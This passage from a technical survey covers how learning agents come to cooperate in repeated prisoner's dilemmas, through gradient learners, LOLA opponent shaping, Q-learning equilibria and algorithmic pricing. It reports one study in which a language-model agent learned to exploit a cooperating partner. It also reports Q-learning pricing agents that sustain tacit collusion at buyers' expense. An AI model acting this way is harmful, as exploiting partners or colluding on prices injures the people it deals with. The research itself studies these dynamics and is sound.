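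The other half of Theorem 1 gives a condition for collapse. It divides the contribution of each agent above the threshold by (1 − Ls)², where L = 0.998 is the highest possible reciprocity. This gives these agents the greatest weight they could have for any agent. If the average contribution is still negative, the population reaches ALLD in a finite number of steps. The condition is very conservative, since a single TFT player among 2,500 agents is enough to violate it.

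Both halves of the theorem hold for any mixture of learning rates. The equal-rate population met the condition for collapse by step 1,900, which guaranteed that it would end at ALLD. The varied-rate population started to forgive before it met the condition for TFT. The theorem does not cover agents that forgive, so this population's rise to GTFT was observed in simulation but not proven.

Theorem 2 concerns populations in which every agent has the maximum p of 0.999. If c/b is below L, the only such population in which no agent gains by slightly changing its forgiveness has everyone at

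q = 1 − c/b − 0.001,

which is GTFT. Two agents with different levels of forgiveness cannot both be content, because the less forgiving one gives more weight to highly reciprocal opponents. Everyone must therefore have the same forgiveness, at the level where reciprocity equals c/b exactly.

At that level, br − c is zero and the payoff formula reduces to V = bq. An agent earns the same long-run average, here 0.499, whatever strategy it uses against GTFT players, so the deviation gain is zero after any history. This depends on payoffs being long-run averages. At δ = 0.9, an agent could gain 0.05 per round, a tenth of the payoff from mutual cooperation, by always defecting against the same GTFT players.

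### An exact equilibrium that can still collapse

An agent surrounded by GTFT players loses nothing by deviating, so it has no incentive to return to GTFT. If everyone becomes slightly more forgiving, reciprocity falls below c/b, and every agent gains by cooperating less. GTFT is therefore an exact fixed point of the learning process, but it is not locally stable. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if all agents share a strategy with reciprocity below c/b and a learning rate that is not too high, their reciprocity never reaches c/b. For c/b = 1/2 and b = 1, the proof covers learning rates up to 0.25.

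In one illustration, 250 agents started at GTFT, with everyone's forgiveness raised by one millionth. When all the agents learned at the same rate, the population lost its forgiveness and moved to ALLD. When their learning rates varied, the population also moved away from GTFT at first, but the slow learners kept a high p and the population returned to GTFT after a series of shrinking oscillations.

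In a broader test, Wolfe and Plotkin displaced a random share of the 250 agents, from 1% to all of them, by up to 0.01 in random directions. They ran the test 500 times for each type of population. Every agent returned to a p of 0.999 in all 500 runs with varied rates, but no agent did in any run with equal rates.

The varied-rate population therefore comes close to the definition of full stability used here. No agent can gain by deviating from GTFT after any history, and the population recovers from small disturbances, although it first moves away from GTFT. This recovery has been shown in simulations but not proved. Wolfe and Plotkin restricted agents to strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, and they note that a larger set would include extortionate strategies, which could change what happens in the unforgiving stage.

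### Noise, population size and changing partners

Noise, like variation in learning rates, can preserve cooperation in a population. Wolfe and Plotkin gave every agent the same learning rate but added a small random change to each update, and the population settled near GTFT. But of 1,000 isolated pairs with noise, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240, and the rest stayed near full cooperation.

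Cooperation was more common when the benefit-to-cost ratio was higher. Greater variation in learning rates lowered the ratio a population needed to cooperate, although at some low ratios no amount of variation produced cooperation. Population size mainly affected how predictable the outcome was. Some populations of ten agents cooperated while others with the same settings did not. With 1,000 agents, nearly all populations with the same settings had the same outcome, because there was less variation in how many strong reciprocators remained after forgiveness collapsed.

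McAvoy and colleagues had earlier found that changing partners could also lead selfish learners to cooperate. They simulated 1,000 learners with memory-one strategies, the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and equal learning rates. When each learner kept the same partner, the average payoff ended slightly above 1, the payoff from mutual defection. When the learners changed partners at random after every learning step, payoffs fell at first, then rose to 3, and the whole population cooperated.

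This appears to conflict with the collapse of Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate population. The models differ in their payoffs and available strategies, among other things, but how agents meet may explain part of the different results. A learner that responds to one partner at a time cannot become less cooperative than ALLD when it meets a defector, but it can become more cooperative when it meets a strong reciprocator. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, a learner averages over all its opponents before updating its strategy, so the defectors can cancel out the effect of the reciprocators.

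Changing partners also helped in a version of the dilemma with payoffs of 9, 3, 0 and −1, where two players do best by taking turns defecting. Fixed pairs mostly defected, while large groups learned to take turns and earned 4 each. But no amount of partner changing helps if everyone starts at ALLD. Groups only slightly larger than two may also not reach the best outcome. In the battle of the sexes, a game in which partners want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, fixed pairs did better than changing ones. McAvoy and colleagues measured payoffs rather than deviation gains, so their results don't show whether the cooperative populations were at equilibrium.

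### Whether selfish learning would itself survive

A learner's designer, or natural selection, could replace selfish learning with another rule. In Clifton and Riché's learning equilibrium, no designer could do better by choosing a different algorithm. McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a rule based on both players' payoffs. When the payoffs are similar, the rule mostly accepts changes that raise their total, but when one player is well ahead, it gives more weight to changes that narrow the gap.

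One such learner is usually enough to get a selfish partner to cooperate, even if both start at ALLD. The learner occasionally cooperates to raise the total payoff, and its aim of equal payoffs limits how far the partner can exploit it. Once it cooperates conditionally, the selfish partner gains by cooperating too. The learner needs both aims. A learner that pursued only the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally and was exploited, and one that pursued only equality tended to end up with equal but low payoffs.

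McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete under the replicator dynamics, with b = 2c. Selfish learning won if agents had fewer than about 20 learning steps before selection acted on their payoffs. After about 60 steps, the other rule took over from any starting share, because pairs of selfish learners had settled into defection. In between, a rule won if it was common enough at the start. Selfish learning is therefore not a learning equilibrium when designers care about long-run payoffs. The competition included only these two rules, so it does not show that the winner could resist every other algorithm.

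People do not seem to learn purely selfishly either. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against a computer program and would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. Against a generous program, cooperation rose from about 31% to 85%. Against an extortionate program, which took most of the gains from cooperation, cooperation stayed at about 33%.

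### Taking the partner's learning into account

Learners can also overcome the problem by predicting how their partners will learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an influential method of this kind, known as LOLA. If θ stands for the probabilities that make up a strategy and η for the learning rate, a selfish learner A changes its strategy by

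η∇ₐVₐ,

where ∇ₐVₐ is the gradient of A's payoff with respect to A's own strategy. A LOLA learner calculates its payoff after B's next learning step instead, assuming that B is a selfish learner with rate η′. This adds a second term:

η∇ₐVₐ + ηη′(∇ᵦVₐ)ᵀ∇ₐ∇ᵦVᵦ.

Here ∇ᵦVₐ describes how A's payoff depends on B's strategy, and ∇ₐ∇ᵦVᵦ describes how A's strategy changes the direction in which B learns. The extra term can therefore reward A for reciprocating enough that B learns to cooperate, a benefit that selfish learning leaves out.

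Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that paid −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, with δ = 0.96. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round and pairs of selfish learners −1.98. LOLA learners acted as TFT would 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for selfish learners. When LOLA learners had to estimate the gradients from play, their consistency with TFT fell to 66.4% and their average payoff to −1.17. Even a perfectly learned TFT would not be fully stable, because its deviation gain is zero only in normal play.

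Foerster and colleagues also tested whether a designer could gain by switching from LOLA to another algorithm. Against a LOLA partner, another LOLA learner earned −1.04, a selfish learner earned −1.54, and a more elaborate version of LOLA that models its partner as a LOLA learner earned −1.17, so neither alternative was profitable. These results measure the deviation gain between learning algorithms for only two deviations. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

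### How LOLA can miss an equilibrium

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed that LOLA can move players away from an exact equilibrium. In their example, two people on a tandem face opposite ways and choose how hard to pedal, x and y. Their losses, which they want to make as small as possible, are

(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y.

Two players each want to pedal forwards, but both suffer if their efforts conflict. If x and y are their choices, any pair with x + y = 1 is a Nash equilibrium. With a learning rate of 0.1, LOLA learners settle where x + y = 4/3. Their average loss there is 4/9, compared with 0 at the equilibria. Either player could reduce its own loss by 1/9 by easing off alone, so both have a positive deviation gain.

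Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant because each learner pushes forward, assuming the other will give way. *COLA* (2022) describes the underlying inconsistency. A LOLA learner assumes its partner is a selfish learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA.

One fix, called LookAhead, removes the part of the update that tries to influence the partner but still anticipates the partner's next step. Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges to a stable fixed point if it starts nearby and the learning rate is low enough. (A stable fixed point is a point where the updates stop and that meets an additional condition on how the gradients change around it.) But LookAhead learners mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the removed part is what rewards reciprocity.

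Letcher and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in Stable Opponent Shaping. It uses the full LOLA update when that agrees with LookAhead's direction, reduces LOLA's influence when the two conflict, and almost removes it near a fixed point. The method keeps LookAhead's guarantee, reaches the equilibria of the tandem game, and plays TFT in the repeated prisoner's dilemma about as often as LOLA.

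The guarantee applies to bad fixed points as well as good ones, so it does not explain why the learners cooperate. Letcher and colleagues chose one of the method's settings to avoid bad fixed points in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof also covers only small changes of strategy, whereas a Nash equilibrium must also hold against large ones.

### Learning from varied partners

An agent that influences its partner's learning can end up exploiting the partner instead of reaching mutual cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language-model agent learned to influence another in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both cooperated often at first. The first agent then cooperated less while its opponent continued to cooperate, and it came close to the maximum possible exploitation. Modelling the partner more accurately may not be enough to produce cooperation. *Empathy Modeling in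 Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) found that agents cooperated only slightly more when they could learn what their partner was like. They cooperated reliably only when they gave enough weight to the partner's payoff.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximize only their own payoffs, and the agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms. The agents were neural networks that based each move on all previous rounds of a 100-round game. Each played half its games against another learner and half against random memory-one strategies, without being told which it faced.

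When Weis and colleagues told the agents whom they were facing, or trained them only against other learners, the agents ended up defecting. Either change removed the need to work out the partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. Weis and colleagues argue that this ability to adapt leads to cooperation because it makes agents open to influence. To test this, they first trained an agent against random fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good response to each within a single game. They then froze this agent's network and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort the first.

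Finally, Weis and colleagues paired two extortionate agents and let both continue learning. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and with one of the two algorithms the pairs learned to cooperate. With the other, a standard method called advantage actor-critic, the pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection. They attribute this to unstable training. Cooperation that emerges from mutual extortion can therefore fail without any newcomer or outside disturbance.

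Training a new agent against a frozen one is also a practical way to look for a deviation gain. If the new agent earns more than the frozen agent's usual partner, the difference is a lower bound on what that partner could gain. With the actor-critic method, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round against the frozen one, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. But the frozen agent had trained only against fixed strategies, so this result does not measure the deviation gain for the agents that eventually cooperated.

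If two of those agents cooperate in all 100 rounds, either could gain at least 1 point, or 0.01 per round, by defecting in the last round instead. Complete cooperation is therefore at best a near-equilibrium. The random strategies used in training show that the agents can adapt to unfamiliar fixed strategies, but they give only limited evidence about new partners, because a new learning algorithm could adapt to the agents in return.

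## Q-learning agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Unlike a gradient learner, a Q-learner learns only from the payoffs it has received, so it must defect to find out whether defection yields a higher payoff and whether the other agent retaliates. How often it experiments therefore affects whether it learns to cooperate and how long the cooperation lasts.

### The learning rule

Let Q(s, a) stand for a Q-learner's estimate of action a in situation s, where s is what both players did in the last round. After every round the agent corrects the one estimate it has just tested. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, write the rule as

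Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[(1 − δ)r + δ max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the higher of the two estimates there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence in the square brackets. The factor 1 − δ keeps the estimates on a per-round scale.

With the standard payoffs, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, suppose an agent values defecting after mutual cooperation at 2.8. It defects and earns 5. It is now in the state where it defected and its partner cooperated, and its higher estimate there is 2. The target for the update is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, so the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls to 2.75. It falls even though the agent earned the highest payoff in the game, because the agent has learned to expect low payoffs in the rounds that follow.

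Most studies use ε-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − ε, the agent takes the action with the higher Q-value, and otherwise it picks one of the two actions at random. At ε = 0.1, each player takes the lower-valued action 5% of the time, and at least one player does so in about 10% of rounds.

Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best strategy for one agent in an unchanging environment if the agent keeps trying every action and lowers the learning rate α in the right way. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, explain why this guarantee fails when the partner learns too. A's environment includes B's strategy, which keeps changing. If B used to retaliate against defection but has stopped, A's low estimate of the value of defecting is out of date, and the actions A takes to update it will change B's strategy again.

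Waltman and Kaymak found a case that breaks the argument that two Q-learners, A and B, must be at a Nash equilibrium if they settle down. According to that argument, once B stops changing, A faces a fixed environment and learns a best reply to it, and the same goes for B.

### Learners without memory

In this model, the agents cannot see the previous round, so neither can retaliate, and the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. To keep the mathematics manageable, the analysis sets the learning rate α to 1, so the estimate for each action is the last payoff it earned, and lets exploration shrink towards zero.

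Two such agents can keep cooperating if the other agent also defected the last time each of them did. Each then values cooperating at R and defecting at P. A single exploratory defection ends this, because the agent that defects earns T and then values defecting more than cooperating. Mutual defection is harder to leave. The agents value cooperating at S and defecting at P, and they escape only if both try cooperating in the same round. Under ε-greedy exploration, both agents explore at once far less often than one does alone, so they mostly defect.

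The result can reverse under Boltzmann exploration, in which agents try lower-rated actions less often. Leaving cooperation requires one trial of an action rated R − P below the usual one, while leaving defection requires two trials of actions rated P − S below it. Waltman and Kaymak proved that the agents converge to cooperation if R − P > 2(P − S) and to defection if the inequality is reversed. At the standard payoffs, the two sides are equal. In their simulations with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, at least 48 of 50 Boltzmann pairs were cooperating after 500,000 rounds at every learning rate tried. Any of these agents could have gained 1 per round by defecting, but exploration had faded before they could discover this.

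Stochastic stability is based on counting the experiments needed to leave each state. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time learners spend in it stays positive as the randomness shrinks to zero. Meylahn and Schäfer report that Dolgopolov (2024) and Xu and Zhao (2024) applied this test to learners without memory in the prisoner's dilemma. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, list Dolgopolov's result among proofs that Q-learning can converge to cooperation for a narrow range of parameters.

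Learners without memory can also keep switching between cooperation and defection. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that the two actions recurred in irregular cycles when the reward for cooperating was high. The agents' estimated value of cooperating was usually higher than that of defecting, but occasionally it fell below. Both agents then defected, earned little, and soon went back to cooperating. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived the condition for such a state to exist in a game where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. The exploration rate must be below 1 − √(c/b), or about 29% when b = 2c. They call the state a pseudo-equilibrium because defection is still the better action, but the agents try it too rarely to learn this.

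### Three equilibria under exploration

With a memory of one round, cooperation can rest on retaliation. The three symmetric equilibria that Usui and Ueda identified are ALLD, grim trigger and WSLS. Without exploration, two grim-trigger players who start out cooperating do as well as two WSLS players. At ε = 0.1, with strategies held fixed, the long-run shares of rounds are very different:

| Both players use | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
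|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90% |
| Grim trigger | 2.5% | 9.5% | 88% |
| WSLS | 82% | 9.5% | 9% |

Under grim trigger, cooperation lasts about ten rounds before one player experiments with defecting. It resumes only when both players experiment with cooperating in the same round, which takes 400 rounds on average. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players usually return to cooperation two rounds after one of them experiments with defecting.

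Exploration also changes which strategies are equilibria. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, derived the equilibrium conditions for a close relative of Q-learning that averages the values of the agent's next actions instead of taking the highest. In one of their games (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.2), WSLS is an equilibrium only if δ exceeds 0.50 when exploration is negligible, 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.35, WSLS is not an equilibrium for any δ.

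Grim trigger also has an upper limit on δ. At ε = 0.1 in the same game, it is an equilibrium only for δ between 0.38 and 0.90. A very patient player stuck in mutual defection does better to keep offering cooperation, because the partner will eventually cooperate by accident and the period of mutual cooperation that follows outweighs the losses from waiting. Geng and colleagues likewise found grim trigger unstable among patient agents that explore little.

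### Whether learning converges to cooperation

Usui and Ueda had the players take turns learning a best reply while the other player's strategy stayed fixed. According to *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Meylahn and Janssen reached the same kind of best-reply dynamics with Q-learners that collect a very large batch of rounds before each update.

These results show where learning can stop, but agents may rarely reach those points. Barfuss and Meylahn calculate that if both agents jump straight to their best replies, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of strategies lead to WSLS. When agents instead took smaller steps, with α and ε below 0.1 and δ = 0.99, and learned from perfect averages, they reached WSLS from up to 40–50% of random starting estimates.

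A proof that learners get all the way from defection to WSLS comes from Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. It assumes self-play, meaning that both players act from one shared table of estimates, and starting estimates for cooperation that are optimistic in a precise sense. Raise R to 4 in the standard game and set δ = 0.6. Suppose both players begin by defecting everywhere, do not explore, and start with these estimates:

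| Last round | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 2 | 2.5 |
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3.5 |

At first both players defect in every round and earn 1. Only their estimate for defecting after mutual defection changes, falling from 2.5 towards 1. When it falls below 2, both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A round of mutual defection followed by this alternation is worth 2.125 per round, and the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards that figure from 3.5. When it falls below 3, both players start cooperating after mutual cooperation too. They then earn 4 in every round, which reinforces cooperation. They would still defect after a round in which only one player cooperated, so they have learned WSLS.

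If the starting estimate for cooperating after mutual defection were below 1, the players would never leave ALLD. If the starting estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation were below 2.125, they would alternate forever.

The temptation payoff T does not affect the path to cooperation. Two players who share one Q-table and do not explore always make the same move, so neither ever earns T or S. Bertrand and colleagues separately assume that δ is high enough for WSLS to be an equilibrium, and that assumption, not the learning, removes the gain from defecting.

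The proof extends to a small, constant amount of exploration. If exploration and the learning rate α are both low enough, the players reach WSLS or the alternating strategy with high probability, after a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The theorem does not guarantee that they stay there. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, cooperation was common when both rates were low and absent when players made the lower-rated move 20% of the time. Neural-network versions of the learner also ended at WSLS after training first against a random opponent and then against themselves with decreasing exploration.

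Self-play matters because two agents with separate tables would not switch from defection to cooperation in the same round. One would cooperate while the other still defected, and would earn S. Bertrand and colleagues regard self-play as the main limitation of their analysis. They point to Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, in which agents with separate tables moved among several strategies but mostly played WSLS.

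### How much of the time agents cooperate if exploration never stops

A deployed program may need to keep exploring because its market or opponents can change, so Meylahn and Schäfer keep both ε and α constant. The two agents then never stop learning and keep moving among the 256 pairs of strategies. The sensible measure of cooperation is therefore occupation time, the fraction of a long run that the agents spend at each pair.

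Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if α is small enough, the agents return infinitely often to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. A player's random moves can resemble any given strategy for long enough that its partner learns the best reply to that strategy. The probability of this is tiny but never falls to zero, so in an endless run it keeps happening. A pair of ALLD players is always one of these recurring pairs, so cooperation is never permanent. Mutual defection is not permanent either if some cooperative strategy is a best reply to anything.

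The requirement that α be "small enough" is severe. The formula in their proof puts the limit on α below 0.0004 for any δ of 0.55 or more, and their main simulations use learning rates of at least 0.1. Recurrence may well hold at those rates, but the theorem does not establish it.

Meylahn and Schäfer also conjecture that the occupation times settle to a single distribution, whatever the agents' first estimates were. Their proof is incomplete without one technical condition, a kind of smoothness in how probabilities change with the estimates, and they are unsure whether the process satisfies it. Their simulations are consistent with the conjecture.

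To predict which strategy takes up most of the time, they use a heuristic. A pair leaves an equilibrium when luck reverses the order of two estimates in some situation, and this should happen most easily where the gap between them is smallest. Exploration aside, an ALLD player who cooperates once loses P − S, whatever happened in the last round. A WSLS player is most vulnerable after mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Defecting then gains T − R at once and loses δ(R − P) in the next round, when both players defect, so the gap is δ(R − P) − (T − R). WSLS should outlast ALLD when its smallest gap is the larger of the two. With exploration included, this happens when δ exceeds the critical discount factor

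δᶜ = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

Here T = 1, S = 0, P = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The middle column lists the δ above which WSLS is an equilibrium, the point where its smallest gap becomes positive.

| R | WSLS is an equilibrium above | WSLS should outlast ALLD above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | no δ below 1 | no δ below 1 (the formula gives 1.31) |

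With R = 0.7 and δ = 0.75, neither player could gain by abandoning WSLS, yet the pair should defect most of the time because the learners' own noise pushes them out of a shallow equilibrium. At the standard payoffs, the formula gives 1.5 even without exploration, so defection should dominate however patient the agents are.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, δ, ε and α. For each they ran ten simulations of 200 million periods from very different starting estimates. They chose ranges in which the starting point had mostly stopped mattering by the end, with ε and α between 0.1 and 0.2 and δ no higher than 0.85. (At one move a minute, 200 million periods would take 380 years, though many runs settled sooner.)

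They scored the predictions by macro F1, which is high when a rule finds most cases of each outcome with few false alarms. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5.

| Outcome to predict | Score |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy pairs take up more than half the time | 0.91–0.92 |
| Mutual defection occurs in fewer than half of all rounds | about 0.95 |
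| Mutual cooperation occurs in at least half of all rounds | 0.6–0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation is at least half as common as between two WSLS players | 0.7–0.9 |

The formula thus predicts very well when agents escape from defection, but much less well when they cooperate fully. Near the threshold, agents spend many rounds with one cooperating and the other defecting, taking equal turns in each role. The first row also counts some partial cooperation. It covers only five common strategy pairs, and one of the three counted as cooperative is the alternating strategy from Bertrand and colleagues' proof, in which both agents defect every other round.

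This is still a striking result for a heuristic that ignores α and the size of the fluctuations. It holds less well when learning is slow: at ε = α = 0.025, the first score drops to 0.82 and the runs still depend on where they started. Meylahn and Schäfer note that they have not shown why a firm would choose such an algorithm, so it remains open whether one designer could gain by deviating from it.

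### What random fluctuations do

In Barfuss and Meylahn's study, agents that learned from perfect averages reached win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) at best about half the time. When the same agents learned from finite batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, so that luck affected each update, the share at WSLS rose steadily to over 80%. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that noise moves pairs out of every equilibrium but out of WSLS least often, so pairs accumulate there.

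The critical discount factor supports their guess. At ε = 0.1, it is about 0.90 for one of their two games and 0.63 for the other, both below the δ of 0.99 they used. Noise favours whichever equilibrium is harder to leave, so by the same logic pairs should accumulate at ALLD when δ is below the critical value.

Geng and colleagues calculated the rates of leaving for a simpler case, the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator (R > T > P > S). For learners without memory, a batch size of B and little exploration, the rates are roughly

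exp[−B(R − T)²/α(T − P)²] for leaving cooperation, and

exp[−B(P − S)²/α(R − S)²] for leaving defection.

The numerators contain the gaps between action values that Meylahn and Schäfer compare. The denominators reflect how much the payoffs from an agent's occasional experiments vary, which their heuristic leaves out. With R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times the exponent for leaving defection. Larger batches make both moves exponentially rarer, so agents that start out defecting can keep defecting for a very long time when batches are large.

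More noise is not always better. Barfuss and Meylahn saw little cooperation at ε = 0.3 and slow learning at ε = 0.03.

### Memory and foresight

An agent's memory can mean how much of the past it sees or how slowly it forgets. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) extends Usui and Ueda's analysis to agents that remember two rounds instead of one and finds further equilibria.

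Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, use "strong memory" in the other sense, to mean a low learning rate. Their agents learned to act much like WSLS players when α was low and δ was high. Otherwise the agents grew tolerant of their partner's defections, cooperation became unstable, and ALLD took over. Ding and colleagues suggest that this tolerance may be an early sign that cooperation will collapse. The pattern resembles the drift from TFT to ALLC in evolving populations.

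Agents can also learn which whole strategy to use. Geng and colleagues let learners choose from 100 rules that respond to the partner's last move, with b = 5 and c = 1. The learners went from ALLD through TFT to GTFT. They then cycled endlessly among GTFT, ALLC and a rule that does the opposite of TFT, while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

Foresight helps learners with a memory to cooperate, as the folk theorem suggests. With b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.999, Geng and colleagues' simulated agents began at ALLD and learned WSLS as exploration fell to 1%. But a high δ also makes learning noisier and slower. Each estimate then depends heavily on other estimates, and Meylahn and Schäfer note that its variance grows in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). They simulated no δ above 0.85 because, at that value, many pairs were still switching slowly between strategies after 200 million periods.

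## Pricing algorithms in simulated and real markets

Two sellers of similar goods face a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses among many prices instead of two actions. Both do well if both keep their prices high, but either can win customers by charging slightly less. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Researchers studying other settings hope to find that cooperation is stable, but competition authorities have reason to fear stable cooperation between sellers because it benefits them at the buyers' expense.

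### Price competition as a prisoner's dilemma

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learners set prices in a standard model of such a market. Each of two sellers pays 1 to supply a unit. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

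where the final 1 represents the option of buying from neither. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. In a single round, the equilibrium price is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. If these were the only two prices, the profits per 100 potential customers would be as follows, with A's profit first.

| | B charges 1.92 | B charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.92** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
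| **A charges 1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

These payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation is larger when sellers can choose other prices, because the best one-round reply to 1.92 is about 1.66, which earns 41.2. Grim trigger then supports the monopoly price if δ is above about 0.4. When sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, those who still buy pay about 30% more, and the share of buyers who buy from neither seller rises from 6% to 27%.

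### Measuring the deviation gain

Calvano and colleagues let each agent choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The agents remembered both prices from the last round, so each faced 225 possible situations and had to learn 3,375 estimates, compared with eight in the prisoner's dilemma. The discount factor was 0.95. In the main experiment the exploration rate after t rounds was e^(−0.000004t), which is 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. A session ended once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

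Over 1,000 sessions, average profits ended 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, or at about 32 on the table's scale. The agents could earn such high profits without being at an equilibrium, since each might have overlooked a profitable price cut. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues froze agent B's strategy after training and calculated agent A's best reply to it, then did the same with the roles reversed, much as García and van Veelen had tested their automata. A's deviation gain is the percentage of its payoff that it loses by using its learned strategy instead of the best reply. Because B reacts only to the last round's prices, A could not do better with a longer memory, so the test covers every deviation that uses the 15 prices.

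| Prices at the end of the session | Share of sessions | Profit gain | Both agents best-responding | Average loss in normal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64% | 86% | 67% | 0.1% |
| Two-round cycle | 24% | 85% | 29% | 0.2% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 79% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| All sessions | 100% | 85% | 50.5% | 0.2% |

In about half the sessions, collusion was an exact Nash equilibrium. In the rest, it was a near-equilibrium in which an agent could typically gain a few tenths of a percent by changing its strategy. For comparison, 0.2% of a payoff of 3 is 0.006, far below the 0.11 that a player can gain against win-stay, lose-shift at δ = 0.9. Many of the agents that missed the best reply had chosen the available price just above or below the ideal one.

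The high prices did not depend on these mistakes, since profits were just as high in the sessions that reached an exact equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues also tested 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration faded. Exact equilibrium became rare when the agents explored little, but the average loss in normal play never exceeded 1.2%.

Results were weaker for situations that normal play does not reach. The loss averaged 1.8% over all 225 situations, and it was also 1.8% in the sessions where normal play was an exact equilibrium. This average weights every situation equally, so the loss in a few of them could be much larger. The agents very rarely learned a subgame-perfect equilibrium, without which the collusion is not fully stable.

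### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested what deterred price cuts by forcing one trained agent to undercut the other for a single round, using the price that would earn the most in that round. Both agents then followed their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level, in most cases within five to seven rounds.

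Forced price cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. On average, they lowered the deviating agent's discounted profits by 3–4%, which is 60–80% of one round's profit at a discount factor of δ = 0.95. When both agents had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next round, regardless of the size of the forced cut.

Prices could also return to their old level mechanically, without any punishment. Calvano and colleagues reject this explanation because, after a small price cut, both agents charged even less in the next round before prices recovered. They never observed grim trigger, which works badly when agents explore.

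In 92% of sessions, the learned strategies led back to the usual prices from all 225 possible price pairs. But the agents had stopped exploring, so this shows only that prices recover when the strategies stay the same, not that the strategies would survive further learning. Q-learners that explore at a constant rate keep moving between cooperation and defection.

Changing an agent's partner disrupted coordination more than a price cut did. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained agents with partners from other sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, evidently because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The agents continued to learn without exploring, and profits recovered almost to their earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

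Two controls tested whether collusion depended on the ability to punish and on concern for later profits. Agents without memory cannot punish, and their profit gain ended only slightly above the 12% or so that comes from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest price on the grid. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ, the weight agents place on later profits, the gain fell steadily to 16% at δ = 0.35. It rose slightly at lower values, which they attribute to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

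Other changes weakened collusion without ending it.

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, steady demand | 85% |
| Two sellers, randomly varying demand | 70–80% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

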